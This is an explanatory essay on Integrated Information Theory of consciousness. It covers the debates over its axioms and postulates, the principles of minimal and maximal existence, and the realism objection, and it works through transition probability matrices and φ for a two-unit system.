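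Bayne proposes instead to treat consciousness as a natural kind, like hepatitis. Doctors started with a cluster of symptoms, found the viruses that explained them, and could then test for the viruses directly. Researchers could likewise look for signs of consciousness that occur together and then for the mechanism behind them. Mørch objects that this mechanism would belong to many kinds at once, some broad enough to include machines and some not, and that the method doesn't determine which kind matters. Bayne agrees that the difficulty is serious. He also thinks IIT could survive the change of method, and counts it in the theory's favour that it naturally explains the unity of human consciousness.

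### What does inconceivability show?

IIT's proponents have an answer to Bayne's point about cephalopods. They argue that the alternatives to the axioms are absurd for any experience, so they aren't generalizing from human experience. The case for the axioms therefore depends on how good those arguments are.

Sometimes an exception is inconceivable because of what the words mean, as with a married bachelor. The argument for intrinsicality works the same way. If "experience" means that there is something it is like *for someone*, then an experience for no one is a contradiction. That makes the axiom certain, and it isn't empty, because some things, such as toasters, don't exist for themselves. But it adds nothing about consciousness that wasn't already in the definition of "experience".

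A simple way to test an argument for an axiom is to apply it to something other than experience. Tononi and Boly's defence of the information axiom works equally well for toasters, because a different toaster would still be a specific toaster, and a generic toaster is inconceivable. The argument for integration is more specific to experience, because many things, such as a pair of shoes, can be reduced to separate parts.

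In other cases the absurdity is harder to identify. Klein gives the example of Euclid's postulates, which seemed obvious for centuries until mathematicians showed that geometries with a different parallel postulate are consistent. A mathematician can settle such a question by constructing a model in which the supposedly absurd postulate holds. Nobody knows how to do this for an experience with a vague border or without any parts. When Tononi and Boly find such an experience absurd and Bayne does not, the conceivability test cannot decide between them.

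The test is reliable when someone can state the contradiction. For exclusion, Tononi and Boly state one only for an experience that is not all it is, and for composition, only for an experience that feels no way at all. Critics instead raise much less extreme cases, a borderline hum and a sensation without parts.

### Why these five?

In 2015, Tononi included independence among his criteria for the axioms. Mathematicians usually show that an axiom is independent by finding something that satisfies all the others but not that one. IIT's proponents can't do this, because they hold that every conceivable experience satisfies all five axioms. They can do it only for the postulates, since a physical system may, for example, be integrated without having more integrated information than every set that overlaps it.

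Judging by their wording alone, the axioms are not fully independent. Exclusion seems to include integration, because an experience that is "this whole" is a whole. This overlap is harmless if the axioms are just a useful way of describing what experience is like. But it makes the number five look like a matter of presentation, and someone else could reasonably divide the same material into four or six axioms.

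Niccolo Negro, another commenter on the symposium, thinks the list of axioms is too short. He argues that the axioms describe a scene that a subject passively receives, whereas he also experiences himself as able to change it. Mørch replies that we can conceive of creatures that have experiences but no sense of agency, which the philosopher Galen Strawson calls "weather watchers". Her reply follows IIT's own test, and it is convincing if the idea of such creatures is as coherent as it sounds.

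Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, try to give the list a more principled basis. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. Its central idea is the *universal property*, which identifies an object by how every other candidate relates to it. Suppose two patches on the bedroom wall overlap. Many patches lie inside both, but only the overlap contains all the others, which identifies it without listing its points. Similarly, the patch made by joining the two is the smallest one that contains both.

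IIT's proponents already use the largest and the smallest to decide what exists, which is what suggested the connection. Phillips and Tsuchiya match each axiom to a construction in category theory:

| Axiom | Construction | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | "Endo" arrows | Arrows that lead from something back to itself |
| Information | Limit or colimit | The best fit from which arrows lead to all the given parts, or to which arrows lead from them |
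| Integration | Colimit | The most economical whole into which connected parts all fit |
| Exclusion | Limit or colimit | As for information |
| Composition | Product or coproduct | The simplest limits and colimits, for parts with no arrows between them |

The slogan "Consciousness is a universal property" sums up the idea. "Universal" has its technical meaning here, and the slogan does not mean that everything is conscious.

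The table suggests that four of the axioms are closely related, since products and coproducts are themselves limits and colimits. It doesn't show that any axiom follows from another, and Phillips and Tsuchiya organize the five axioms around three principles rather than deriving them all from one. They also used IIT's list to choose the mathematics, while acknowledging that many other choices were possible. Their work could make the axioms more precise, but it can't be independent evidence that these are the right five, because a different list would have led them to different constructions.

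## How does an axiom become a requirement on a physical system?

The axioms describe experience and do not mention brains, neurons or causes. To check whether a set of neurons is "one whole", a researcher first has to know what that would mean for something physical. IIT's proponents therefore make a few assumptions about the world outside experience and use them to restate each axiom as a *postulate*, a requirement on the cause–effect power of a substrate. A *substrate* is any set of units that someone could observe and manipulate.

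### Four assumptions about the world

The person in the bedroom closes their eyes, opens them again and finds the same wall and bed. *Realism*, the assumption that something exists and persists independently of that person's experience, explains this. The alternative is solipsism, the view that only one's own experience exists. Tononi and Boly concede that solipsism may be impossible to disprove, but reject it because it explains nothing. Realism is a minimal assumption at this stage, since it leaves open what is out there and whether the bed exists *as a bed*.

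*Operational physicalism* adds a way of finding out what physically exists, by manipulating things and observing the results. Someone who pushes a sheet of paper off a desk sees it fall every time. The paper "takes a difference" from the push and "makes a difference" to what the person sees. IIT defines physical existence as this reliable ability, called cause–effect power, rather than as being made of matter. Mass, charge and the laws of nature have no separate role, because a complete table of which states follow which, and with what probability, would already include everything they contribute. Nobody can push a distant star, so astronomers have to reason by analogy with things they can manipulate.

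*Atomism* is the assumption that a complete account should start from the smallest units that can take and make a difference, and that these units change state in discrete steps. Grasso and colleagues stress that this is a methodological rule and does not imply that the smallest things are the most real. The units that matter for consciousness may be neurons or groups of neurons rather than molecules.

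*Finitism* is the assumption that there are finitely many of these smallest units. Tononi and Boly need it because IIT repeatedly requires finding the largest or smallest of many values, and an infinite set of values may have neither. The fractions 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on get closer to 1, but none is the largest. If integrated information rose like this across infinitely many overlapping sets of units, no set would have the most, and IIT would give no way to identify the conscious one.

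Atomism and finitism suit computer models better than they suit known physics. The most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields, and Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT would have to be reformulated in terms of such fields to be compatible with them. A neuroscientist can reasonably ignore this problem and treat neurons as units, but it still matters for IIT because the theory's search for the right units starts from the finest ones there are.

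### From Plato's "or" to IIT's "and"

The zeroth postulate is the physical counterpart of the axiom that experience exists. It requires the substrate of consciousness to have cause–effect power, which is how IIT defines physical existence. IIT calls this definition the *principle of being*.

Albantakis and colleagues relate this principle to a passage in Plato's *Sophist*. A visitor from Elea proposes that a thing exists if it has any power, however slight, to affect something else or be affected, and concludes that "entities are nothing else but power". Philosophers call this the Eleatic principle. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti held a similar view.

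Plato's visitor accepts either the power to affect other things or the power to be affected, whereas IIT requires both. If a computer switched a lamp on and off but the lamp's light and heat never affected anything, the lamp would exist by the visitor's standard, since the computer affects it, but not by IIT's. Something that acted on other things but that nothing could affect would not physically exist under IIT either. Requiring both powers fits the operational definition, since an experimenter can't manipulate what nothing affects or observe what has no effects.

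Replacing "or" with "and" also matters for the calculation. IIT measures how integrated a system is in its causes and in its effects, then keeps the lower value, so a system that scores zero on either counts as not integrated. If a system needed only one of the two powers to exist, there would be little reason to prefer the lower value.

The zeroth axiom doesn't imply that a physical thing must do something to exist, because a person can be certain that their experience exists and still think otherwise. IIT's proponents can reply that a thing that does nothing would never help to explain anything, which is a good reason to ignore it but doesn't prove that it can't exist.

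### The five pairs

| Property | Axiom | Postulate | Carried over | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | An experience exists for itself | The substrate must take and make a difference within itself | Reference to itself and not to an outsider | Being *for* a subject becomes acting on oneself |
| Information | It is this one | In its current state, the substrate must select this cause–effect state | Being particular, not generic | One cause state and one effect state have to win |
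| Integration | It is a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | The substrate must specify that state as a whole, irreducible to separate subsets | Irreducibility | The parts are units, and irreducibility has degrees |
| Exclusion | It is this whole, neither less nor more | The substrate must specify that state as this whole set of units | A definite border | The border surrounds units, which must also have a definite size and time step |
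| Composition | It consists of distinctions and relations | Subsets of units must specify causes and effects that can overlap | Components and ties between them | Components are causal powers, and ties are overlaps |

Each postulate adds something to its axiom, although the two are worded similarly. For example, a thermostat and the room it heats together take and make a difference within themselves, because the temperature switches the heating and the heating changes the temperature. Few people would conclude that they exist *for* themselves, and IIT doesn't imply it, because a conscious system has to satisfy all five postulates.

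The intrinsicality postulate also affects how IIT measures cause–effect power. IIT treats units outside the system as fixed background conditions. It also treats all the system's possible states as equally likely to begin with, because how often an observer has seen each one should make no difference to what the system is for itself.

The information postulate goes further beyond its axiom. A system in a given state can usually move to several next states with different probabilities, and IIT requires the system to select one as its effect. But a complete list of the probabilities would be just as specific as a single state, so the axiom that an experience is "this one" gives no reason to prefer the single state.

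Integration is probably the closest match, since its axiom and postulate both describe a whole that does not reduce to parts. The match is still imperfect, because a physical system can be slightly or strongly integrated, while an experience is simply one experience. Composition is harder to judge. The person in the bedroom sees a hand lying on a book, and IIT proposes that this relation corresponds physically to certain causes and effects involving the same units in the same state. The resemblance is quite abstract, so the case for it depends on whether IIT can reconstruct particular experiences in detail.

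### Two principles for settling choices

The postulates leave many choices open. For example, a researcher could divide a system in many places, and several overlapping sets of units may all be integrated to some extent. IIT settles these choices with two further principles.

The *principle of minimal existence* is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The *principle of maximal existence* is that "what exists is what exists the most", and the theory uses it to choose between competing candidates.

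| Choice | Principle | What IIT selects |
|---|---|---|
| Which cause state and effect state does the system specify? | Maximal | The states with the most intrinsic information |
| How integrated is the system, or one of its components? | Minimal | Its value at the division where it is least integrated |
| Do causes or effects set the value? | Minimal | Whichever side is less integrated |
| Which of several overlapping sets is the conscious one? | Maximal | The set with the most integrated information |
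| How large are its units, and how long are its time steps? | Maximal | The sizes that give the set the most integrated information |
| Over which units does a subset have its cause and its effect? | Maximal | The units over which the subset's power is most irreducible |

Suppose there are three ways to divide a set X, which would destroy 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 units of information. For an overlapping set Y, the losses are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring a correction for the number of connections cut, the principle of minimal existence gives each set the value of its smallest loss, which is 0.1 for X and 0.2 for Y. The principle of maximal existence then selects Y because its value is larger, even though the most damaging division of X destroys more information than any division of Y.

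Minimal existence is fairly easy to defend for integration. If a system can be divided in one place without any loss, it is really two systems, however much damage other divisions would do. Maximal existence is more controversial. France is larger and more powerful than Normandy, but Normandy still exists. IIT's proponents would reply that France and Normandy exist only relative to people, and that the principle selects what exists for itself. Tononi and Boly compare maximal existence to the principle of least action, from which physicists can derive how objects move. Physicists accept that principle because its detailed predictions are correct, and maximal existence would need the same kind of support.

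### Why a postulate is not a deduction

Unlike an axiom, a postulate can be denied without absurdity. Tononi and Boly mention several kinds of system that would not satisfy the postulates: those that are not integrated, act only on other things, have only an average effect, or have arbitrary borders.

These examples show only that some physical systems lack the required properties. Someone who denies a postulate has to claim that such a system could be *conscious*, but that isn't contradictory either. It would be very surprising if a machine whose two halves never interact supported a single experience, but one experience doesn't logically require one connected machine. In general, a substrate need not share the properties of the experience it supports, just as the neurons behind an experience of white need not be white.

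IIT therefore needs a further assumption, that every essential property of experience has a counterpart in cause–effect power. IIT accepts this because a physical account of experience would leave any property without a counterpart unexplained. Albantakis and colleagues call this an "inference to a good explanation". In their view, a good explanation covers many facts in a unified and precise way. It is also consistent with itself and with the rest of our knowledge, is simpler than its rivals and makes testable predictions. For example, they count it as a strength that IIT applies the same requirements to whole systems and to the components inside them. IIT's proponents say "good" rather than "best" because they doubt that anyone can judge which explanation is best.

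Scientists often reason this way, and it's sensible here, but the certainty of an axiom doesn't carry over to its postulate. All five axioms could be true and one of the postulates false, or two different postulates could express the same axiom equally well. Tononi and Boly write that it "should be possible to demonstrate" that the postulates and principles together pick out a unique entity, so this proof is still to come. Even with that proof, the postulates could still be the wrong ones.

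### From a border to a maximum

Exclusion is the best test of how much the step adds. The argument runs from the border of the person's experience to the claim that only the most integrated set of units is conscious:

1. The experience contains what it contains, neither less nor more.
2. Its substrate is therefore a definite set of units.
3. Where several overlapping sets are integrated, the conscious one is the set with the most integrated information.
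4. The other sets are not conscious at all.

Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, in which a is OFF and B and C are ON. Unit a alone has integrated information of 0.06, the pair aB has 0.17, and all three together (aBC) have 0.13. According to IIT, aB is conscious, but neither a nor aBC is.

The axiom supports the first claim, and it also supports the second if experiences and substrates have matching properties. It doesn't favour aB over aBC, because an experience supported by aBC would also have a definite border. So would an experience selected by a different rule, such as "the largest integrated set". The axiom supports the fourth claim even less, since introspection can't rule out overlapping experiences.

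The older wording of the postulate hid this gap. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* (Fallon and Blackmon, 2021) quotes a version that required the set to be the one "over which it is maximally irreducible". The current postulate requires only "this whole set of units", and the requirement of maximal irreducibility comes from the principle of maximal existence. The current wording is better because it lets a reader accept the postulate and reject the principle.

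Albantakis and colleagues argue that if a set exists as a conscious entity because it has the most integrated information, the sets that overlap it are excluded for the same reason. This is true, but it assumes that a set must have the most integrated information to qualify. If any amount were enough, the overlapping sets a, aB and aBC would all qualify.

Tononi and Boly add the principle of sufficient reason, which says there must be a reason why the conscious entity is this one and not another. They combine it with maximal existence and the principle that things with all the same properties are identical, and infer that a unit can support only one conscious entity at a time. But someone who thinks all three sets are conscious hasn't chosen among them, so they don't need a reason for picking one.

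A better argument for exclusion is that, without it, one head might contain an astronomical number of nearly identical subjects. Leaving out any single neuron from a brain would still leave a highly integrated set, and if every integrated set were conscious, each of these sets would be a separate subject. This is a good reason to adopt exclusion as a hypothesis about how many subjects there are.

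### Does anything exist besides experience?

In *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023) argue that IIT's realism conflicts with its view of what exists. Realism requires something to exist independently of our experience. But IIT's proponents hold that everything except conscious entities has only relative existence, and they have written that bodies, tables and rocks "do not truly exist". If only experiences exist, it is hard to see how a world could exist independently of experience.

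Cea and colleagues consider three ways out and reject them all:

- Realism might be only a rule of method. They reply that even someone who adopts a belief for practical purposes adopts its content, and the content here is that an external world exists.
- Rocks might exist in a weaker, relative sense. But a realist about rocks thinks that they would exist without any observers, and "existing for an observer" doesn't provide that.
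- Rocks might have a nature of their own that nobody can know, as Kant thought of things in themselves. But IIT's proponents do claim to know something about this nature, namely that rocks don't exist for themselves.

Their own solution is that the world outside a person's experience consists of other experiences. This keeps a form of realism and avoids solipsism, but it has strange implications. An engineer could build a conscious machine out of wires and logic gates that did not truly exist, and consciousness would have evolved from living things that did not truly exist either.

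IIT's proponents do not seem to have answered this objection directly. The June 2024 contents list of the wiki by Hendren and colleagues includes the question of whether assuming realism makes IIT a realist theory of consciousness, but marks the answer as "in development". Tononi and Boly respond to several other criticisms but not this one.

Their work suggests two replies. One is that a rock may be a *relative* maximum, more integrated than most of the sets that overlap it, as Grasso and colleagues also suggest. Whether a rock has this property depends on its causes and effects, not on whether anyone observes it. "Relative existence" could then mean that an observer *could* detect the rock, which is compatible with realism. But Tononi and Boly want a stronger contrast when they defend free will. They argue that only what exists can cause, and that a person genuinely exists but their neurons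 do not. If neurons exist whether or not anyone observes them, it's much less clear why they can't be causes.

The other reply, which Cea and colleagues mention, is that ordinary objects consist of "ontological dust", a multitude of tiny complexes with almost no consciousness. The engineer's wires would then contain things that truly exist, and a conscious machine would not come from nothing. This is close to Cea and colleagues' own solution, because the external world would again consist of other experiences, most of them extremely faint. The reply works only if every unit belongs to some complex. Tononi and Boly describe a search that continues until it has assigned every unit, but a unit that has no effect on itself and belongs to no loop seems to fail the postulates.

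Cea and colleagues suspected that the theory would be better if wires, neurons and bodies existed independently of minds as long as they had causal power. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* (Cea and Signorelli, 2025) takes up this idea by reconsidering what IIT's mathematics implies about existence. The revision would change the derivation very little, because the postulates require only that researchers could observe and manipulate a substrate, and maximal existence could select which set of units is *conscious* without denying that the others exist. However, IIT's proponents would lose their argument for free will. They would also lose part of their reason for thinking that the most integrated set must be the conscious one, since that reason depends on treating consciousness as the fullest form of existence.

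## How is a physical system written as a transition probability matrix?

IIT's calculations start from a table, the *transition probability matrix* (TPM). It has a row for each state an experimenter could put the system into and a column for each state the system could be in one step later. Each cell contains the probability of going from the row's state to the column's. To fill in a row, the experimenter sets every unit to match the row's state, lets the system update once and records the resulting state, then repeats this enough times to estimate the probabilities. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) sums up the method as "if we do this", "we see that".

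### A system of two units

A simple example system has two units, A and B, each either ON (1) or OFF (0). At every step, A copies B's previous state with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite state. B copies A's previous state with probability 0.8. The system is currently in state 10, which means that A is ON and B is OFF.

From 10, A will probably turn OFF, because B is OFF, and B will probably turn ON, because A is ON. Both happen with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so this is the entry for the next state 01. The same kind of multiplication gives all sixteen entries:

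| State now | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 10 (current) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Each row adds up to 1, because the system has to go somewhere.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if A and B update independently given the previous state. IIT assumes this *conditional independence* for every system. Suppose instead that a hidden coin toss turned both units ON or both OFF. Each unit would be ON half the time, so multiplication would give every joint state a probability of 0.25, but 00 and 11 would each actually have a probability of 0.5, and the other two states would never occur. The previous state of A and B can't explain this correlation, so the description must have left something out, which here is the coin.

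Entangled quantum particles are harder to handle because their correlations don't come from an ordinary missing unit. Mayner (2023) notes in the dissertation *Integrated Information Theory* that IIT's proponents have extended the analysis to finite quantum systems by assuming independence only between subsystems that aren't entangled.

### Setting a state and watching it occur

IIT relies on interventions because observation alone can't distinguish an effect of A on B from the influence of a third unit that drives both. Interventions are written with the *do-operator*, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression p(B | A) is the probability that B will be ON given that someone has seen A ON, and p(B | do(A)) is the probability given that someone has *turned* A ON. Every entry in a TPM is a probability given an intervention.

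Observing a system without intervening can also leave rows of the matrix empty. If A and B copied each other perfectly, a system that started in 10 would alternate between 10 and 01 forever, and an observer would never see what follows 00 or 11. IIT requires those rows because it measures the effect of the current state by comparing it with the effects the other states would have had.

In these comparisons, IIT gives every starting state the same weight, here 1/4. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, criticize much of the theory's mathematics but agree with this choice. The obvious alternative is to weight each state by how often it occurs in a recording, but those frequencies could change as soon as the recording ends.

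However, equal weighting is only as objective as the list of states. If a lamp's possible states are listed as "off", "dim" and "bright", then "off" has a weight of 1/3, but if they are listed as "off" and "on", it has a weight of 1/2. According to IIT, the right description is the one that gives the system the most integrated information, so the equal weights depend on the principle of maximal existence.

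### Causes, noise and background

Each row of the matrix gives the probabilities of the next state. To find the probable causes of the current state, 10, IIT uses the column for 10, which gives the probability that each earlier state would lead to it: 0.08 for 00, 0.72 for 01, 0.02 for 10 and 0.18 for 11. With equal starting weights for the earlier states, Bayes' rule divides each entry by the column's total. The total here happens to be 1, so the entries stay the same, and the most probable earlier state is 01, with a probability of 0.72.

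The weights affect the result. If outside influences had kept the pair in 11 for 70 per cent of the time and in each of the other states for 10 per cent, 11 would be the most probable earlier state under Bayes' rule, with a probability of about 0.61.

To measure integration, IIT cuts connections by replacing them with noise. Suppose a researcher cuts the connection from B to A. A then turns ON with probability (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, the average over B's two states, regardless of B's actual state. B still copies A with probability 0.8. The probability of moving from 10 to 01 therefore falls from 0.72 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and IIT uses drops like this one to calculate φ. Holding B permanently OFF would not be a proper cut, because B would still influence A, making it turn OFF with probability 0.9.

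Grasso and colleagues call this averaging *causal marginalization*. IIT uses another version of it for units outside the system, which it treats as background conditions. In the brain, these probably include cells that relay signals from the senses and the supply of oxygenated blood.

For example, suppose A copies B with probability 0.9 when a third unit C is ON, but only 0.5 when C is OFF. C keeps its own state from one step to the next with probability 0.75, and it is ON now. To find the effects of the current state, IIT fixes C at ON, so A will copy B with probability 0.9. To find the causes, IIT averages over C's possible states one step earlier, when it was ON with probability 0.75. The probability that A copied B is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The pair therefore has different matrices for effects and causes, which would be identical without C.

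In the 2022 preprint of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues held outside units in their current state for both calculations, which would give 0.9 each time. This was wrong for causes, because C may have only just turned ON. They corrected the mistake in the 2023 journal version. In their three-unit example, the integrated information of unit a alone is 0.06 in the preprint and 0.04 in the journal version, but the pair aB has the most in both.

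### Does the matrix leave anything out?

Albantakis and colleagues hold that a complete matrix leaves no separate role for mass, charge or laws of nature. A heavy ball, for example, differs from a light one in how it responds to a push and how it affects whatever it hits. The matrix already includes both, so adding the ball's mass would not improve any prediction. A law of nature would be a short summary of patterns in the matrix.

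This is convincing as a claim about prediction, but a ball could still be more than its entries in a table. Many philosophers would say that a power has to belong to something with a nature of its own. IIT's proponents can reply that experience exists in its own right. But that reply depends on their view of existence, so someone who rejects that view can use the matrix and still believe in mass.

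The claim also implies that two systems with the same matrix, in the same state, would have the same experience, even if one consisted of neurons and the other of transistors. Someone who thinks that chemistry matters to consciousness would have to name a difference that chemistry makes and that no intervention could reveal. A program simulating A and B would not necessarily have whatever experience they have, because Mayner specifies that the units must be ones that someone could actually manipulate. In a computer, those are its physical parts, which have their own matrix.

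Another difficulty is that the probabilities can change. A synapse may strengthen with use, so that the same input has a larger effect next week. Mayner mentions a *principle of becoming*, "powers become what powers do", by which the matrix updates depending on what happens. But a matrix that needs a separate rule for how it changes is incomplete. The obvious solution is to count the strength of each synapse as part of the system's state, which makes the matrix complete again but much larger.

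### Shannon information and integrated information

Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by how much a signal reduces uncertainty, regardless of what the signal means. His formulas can also be applied to the two-unit system. When each starting state is weighted equally, the present state carries about 0.81 bits of information about the next one, with 0.53 bits through the connection from B to A and 0.28 bits through the connection from A to B.

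Suppose instead that each unit copied *itself*, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. The present would still carry 0.81 bits about the future. But A and B would no longer affect each other, so they would be two separate systems, and the pair would have zero integrated information. A theory of unified experience therefore needs a measure that, unlike Shannon information, does not add up across independent channels.

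Zaeemzadeh and Tononi list other differences. Shannon's measure is an average over all of a source's possible states, whereas IIT's applies to the system's current state. Adding units never lowers Shannon information, but a larger set can have less integrated information than a smaller one. In Shannon's theory, overlap among the parts of a signal is redundancy, which engineers can compress away, while in IIT, overlaps among causes and effects are part of the structure of experience.

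Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also describe Shannon information as correlational and integrated information as causal. Lombardi and López had already disputed this contrast in *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* (2018). They argue that Shannon's formulas do not settle what information is, and that treating it as correlation is only one interpretation. They think information has to involve causal links that interventions can reveal, and that this is also the best way to understand IIT.

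They are right about the formulas, since the 0.81 bits above came entirely from interventional probabilities. IIT is causal because it starts from probabilities of this kind. Mayner describes this as the main change from Tononi and Edelman's 1998 proposal, which measured statistical dependence in a brain's observed activity. The formulas also differ in other ways, such as whether they apply to one state and whether they count independent parts.

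### How much has to be known

A TPM requires a finite list of states, discrete time steps and a probability for every cell. With n on-off units, the table has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ cells, which is 16 for two units, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. If the units are conditionally independent, it is enough to record each unit's probability of being ON after each state, which takes about 21 million numbers for twenty units.

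The number of rows still doubles with every added unit. If an experimenter needed one second per row, a system of twenty units would take twelve days and a system of forty would take about 35,000 years. For 80 billion neurons, the number of rows would have about 24 billion digits.

IIT's proponents therefore mostly work with models. They choose an *activation function* for each unit, which gives its probability of turning ON for any combination of inputs, and calculate the matrix from these functions. Grasso and colleagues describe the usual choice, an S-shaped curve that they consider a good approximation to neurons. The matrix then gives the probabilities that interventions would reveal if the model were accurate. The rest of the calculation is harder still, and Barrett and Mediano note that its running time grows faster than exponentially with the number of units.

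### Continuous states and systems with memory

Barrett and Mediano argue that Φ, as IIT 3.0 defined it, often has no definite value even in principle. This would be a serious flaw in a theory that identifies Φ with the quantity of consciousness, because there should be a fact about how conscious a system is.

One of their objections is about how distance is measured. IIT 3.0 compared probability distributions by how far probability would have to "move" to turn one into the other, which requires a distance between states. If two states differ by 3 in one unit and by 4 in another, the distance could be 7 (the sum), 5 (the straight line) or 4 (the larger difference), and the theory gave no reason to choose one over the others. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, suggested choosing the distance that matches how similar experiences feel. But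 that would build into the calculation some of the facts about experience that it is supposed to explain.

Version 4.0 largely avoids this problem. Albantakis and colleagues replaced the old distance with a measure that needs no distance between states, and they cite a proof that it is the only measure with three properties they require. When Barrett and colleagues restated the case against IIT 4.0 in 2026, they left out the objection about distance and kept the other two.

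The second objection is that some quantities have infinitely many possible values. A neuron's membrane voltage has no exact upper or lower limit, and no uniform probability distribution exists over an unlimited range. Researchers could sort voltages into a finite number of bins, but they would then have to show that integrated information doesn't keep growing as the bins get finer.

Kleiner and Tull reply that an even distribution does exist when the range has fixed limits. When the range has no such limits, they propose averaging over a large but finite region around the current state. The result may depend on the size of the region, and IIT can't leave that choice to a researcher. Kleiner and Tull say they don't find these definitions satisfying as a general version of the theory.

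The most difficult objection concerns memory. A TPM gives the next state's probabilities from the present state alone, but in many systems those probabilities also depend on earlier states. Barrett and Mediano use the example of a number S that goes up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability, and a unit X that is ON whenever S is above some threshold. If X is ON now, its probability of staying ON is 0.5 when S is just above the threshold and 1 when S is any higher. The history of X gives some clue to how high S is, but its present state doesn't. S also can't have a uniform distribution, because its range is unlimited.

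IIT has to compare *all* possible ways of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, so a single description without a definite value is enough to undermine the search for the maximum, even one as unnatural as X. Barrett and colleagues add that the usual models of brains have memory of this kind, and conclude that IIT's calculation gives no result for a brain.

Kleiner and Tull propose following the system's whole trajectory from a given state instead of using one-step probabilities. Barrett and colleagues object that this still requires averaging over the unknown states of some units, and that if those units have memory, their present states don't determine what they will do next. For continuous time, Kleiner and Tull prefer a version that looks at where the system ends up in the long-time limit, which has another problem. In a continuous version of the two-unit example, noise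 would eventually erase every trace of the starting state, so the current state would seem to have no effect.

Tajima and Kanai (2017), in *Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics*, instead count the dimensions of a continuous system's attractor, the set of states it settles into. This number stays the same whichever variables a researcher uses to describe the system, which removes one source of arbitrariness. However, they offer it as an indicator of integrated information, and it would not give the value of φ.

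IIT's proponents can reply more simply by appealing to their assumptions of atomism and finitism. If the world consists of finitely many tiny units with finitely many states and no memory, they can give all the fine-grained states equal weight and calculate the coarser probabilities from them. For example, if S had only ten possible values above the threshold, X would stay ON with probability 0.95, because S can fall below the threshold only from the lowest of those values, and does so from there half the time.

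This would make φ definite, but the matrix for X could badly mispredict what X does over several steps, even though it would be accurate for a single step from a randomly chosen value of S. The reply also makes the existence of φ depend on the universe being finite and memoryless at its smallest scale, an assumption that nothing in the axioms supports.

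## Which set of units meets the first four requirements?

Researchers use the first four postulates to identify the *complex*, the set of units that supports an experience. They start from a transition probability matrix and a current state, then calculate the integrated information (φ) of every subset of the units, each of which is a *candidate system*. Where candidates overlap, the one with the highest φ is the complex. *System Integrated Information* set out the current method, and Albantakis and colleagues adopted it with their corrected treatment of outside units.

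In the two-unit example, A copies B's previous state with probability 0.9, B copies A's with probability 0.8, and the current state is 10 (A ON, B OFF). The candidate sets are AB, A alone and B alone.

### Selecting a cause and an effect

The first step is to treat all units outside the candidate as background. The pair has no outside units, so its matrix stays as it is. The next step is to find the effect that the pair specifies most strongly in its current state. For each possible next state, the researcher calculates the *intrinsic information*:

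ii = p(effect | current state) × log₂ [ p(effect | current state) / p(effect) ]

Here p(effect) is the chance probability of the effect, meaning its probability averaged over all the states the system could be in now. The logarithm, called the *informativeness*, measures how far the current state raises the probability of the effect above chance. The factor in front, called the *selectivity*, measures how much of the probability falls on the effect state. In the example, every next state has a chance probability of 0.25.

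| Next state | Selectivity | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −0.09 |
| 01 | 0.72 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −3.64 | −0.07 |
| 11 | 0.08 | −1.64 | −0.13 |

The pair selects 01, with 1.10 *ibits* (intrinsic bits). An ibit is a bit weighted by a probability. It has a different name as a reminder that ibits, unlike ordinary bits, do not always add up across units.

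The formula for causes is similar:

ii = p(cause | current state) × log₂ [ p(current state | cause) / p(current state) ]

The selectivity is calculated backward from the current state using Bayes' rule, while the informativeness is calculated forward and measures how much the cause would have raised the probability of the current state. For the earlier state 01, this again gives 0.72 × log₂(0.72 / 0.25) = 1.10, so the pair selects 01 as its cause too. These selections describe what the pair has the power to do and need not match what happens, since the pair has a 28 per cent chance of going to a state other than 01.

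Multiplying by selectivity lowers the measure when units are noisy. A unit whose next state is certain specifies 1 ibit, and two such units specify 2. But if the second unit behaves randomly, the two together specify only 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 ibits, which is less than the first unit specifies alone. Shannon's measure would stay at 1 bit when the random unit is added. IIT's proponents reason that a system must select one state as a whole, so spreading probability over more states weakens its selection.

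*System Integrated Information* gives an example with four deterministic units that have a cause value and an effect value of 4 ibits each. Making one unit noisy, so that it enters its expected state only 60 per cent of the time, reduces both values to 1.95. If that unit instead duplicates another unit's behaviour, two different earlier states could have led to the current one. This is called *degeneracy*, and it reduces the cause value to 1.5 and the effect value to 3.

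### Finding the weakest cut

The selected states show what the pair specifies, but not whether it does so as a whole. To test this, the researcher cuts connections by replacing them with noise and measures how much less probable the selected effect becomes:

φ = p(effect | current state) × log₂ [ p(effect | current state) / p(effect | current state, after the cut) ]

This is the formula for ii with the probability after the cut in place of the chance probability. Negative results count as zero. There are three ways to cut the pair.

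| Connections cut | Probability of 01 after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B to A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

The *minimum partition* is the cut with the smallest loss per connection, which here is the cut from A to B. The losses on the cause side are the same. If they differed, IIT would use the smaller of the two for each cut. The pair therefore has a φ of 0.49.

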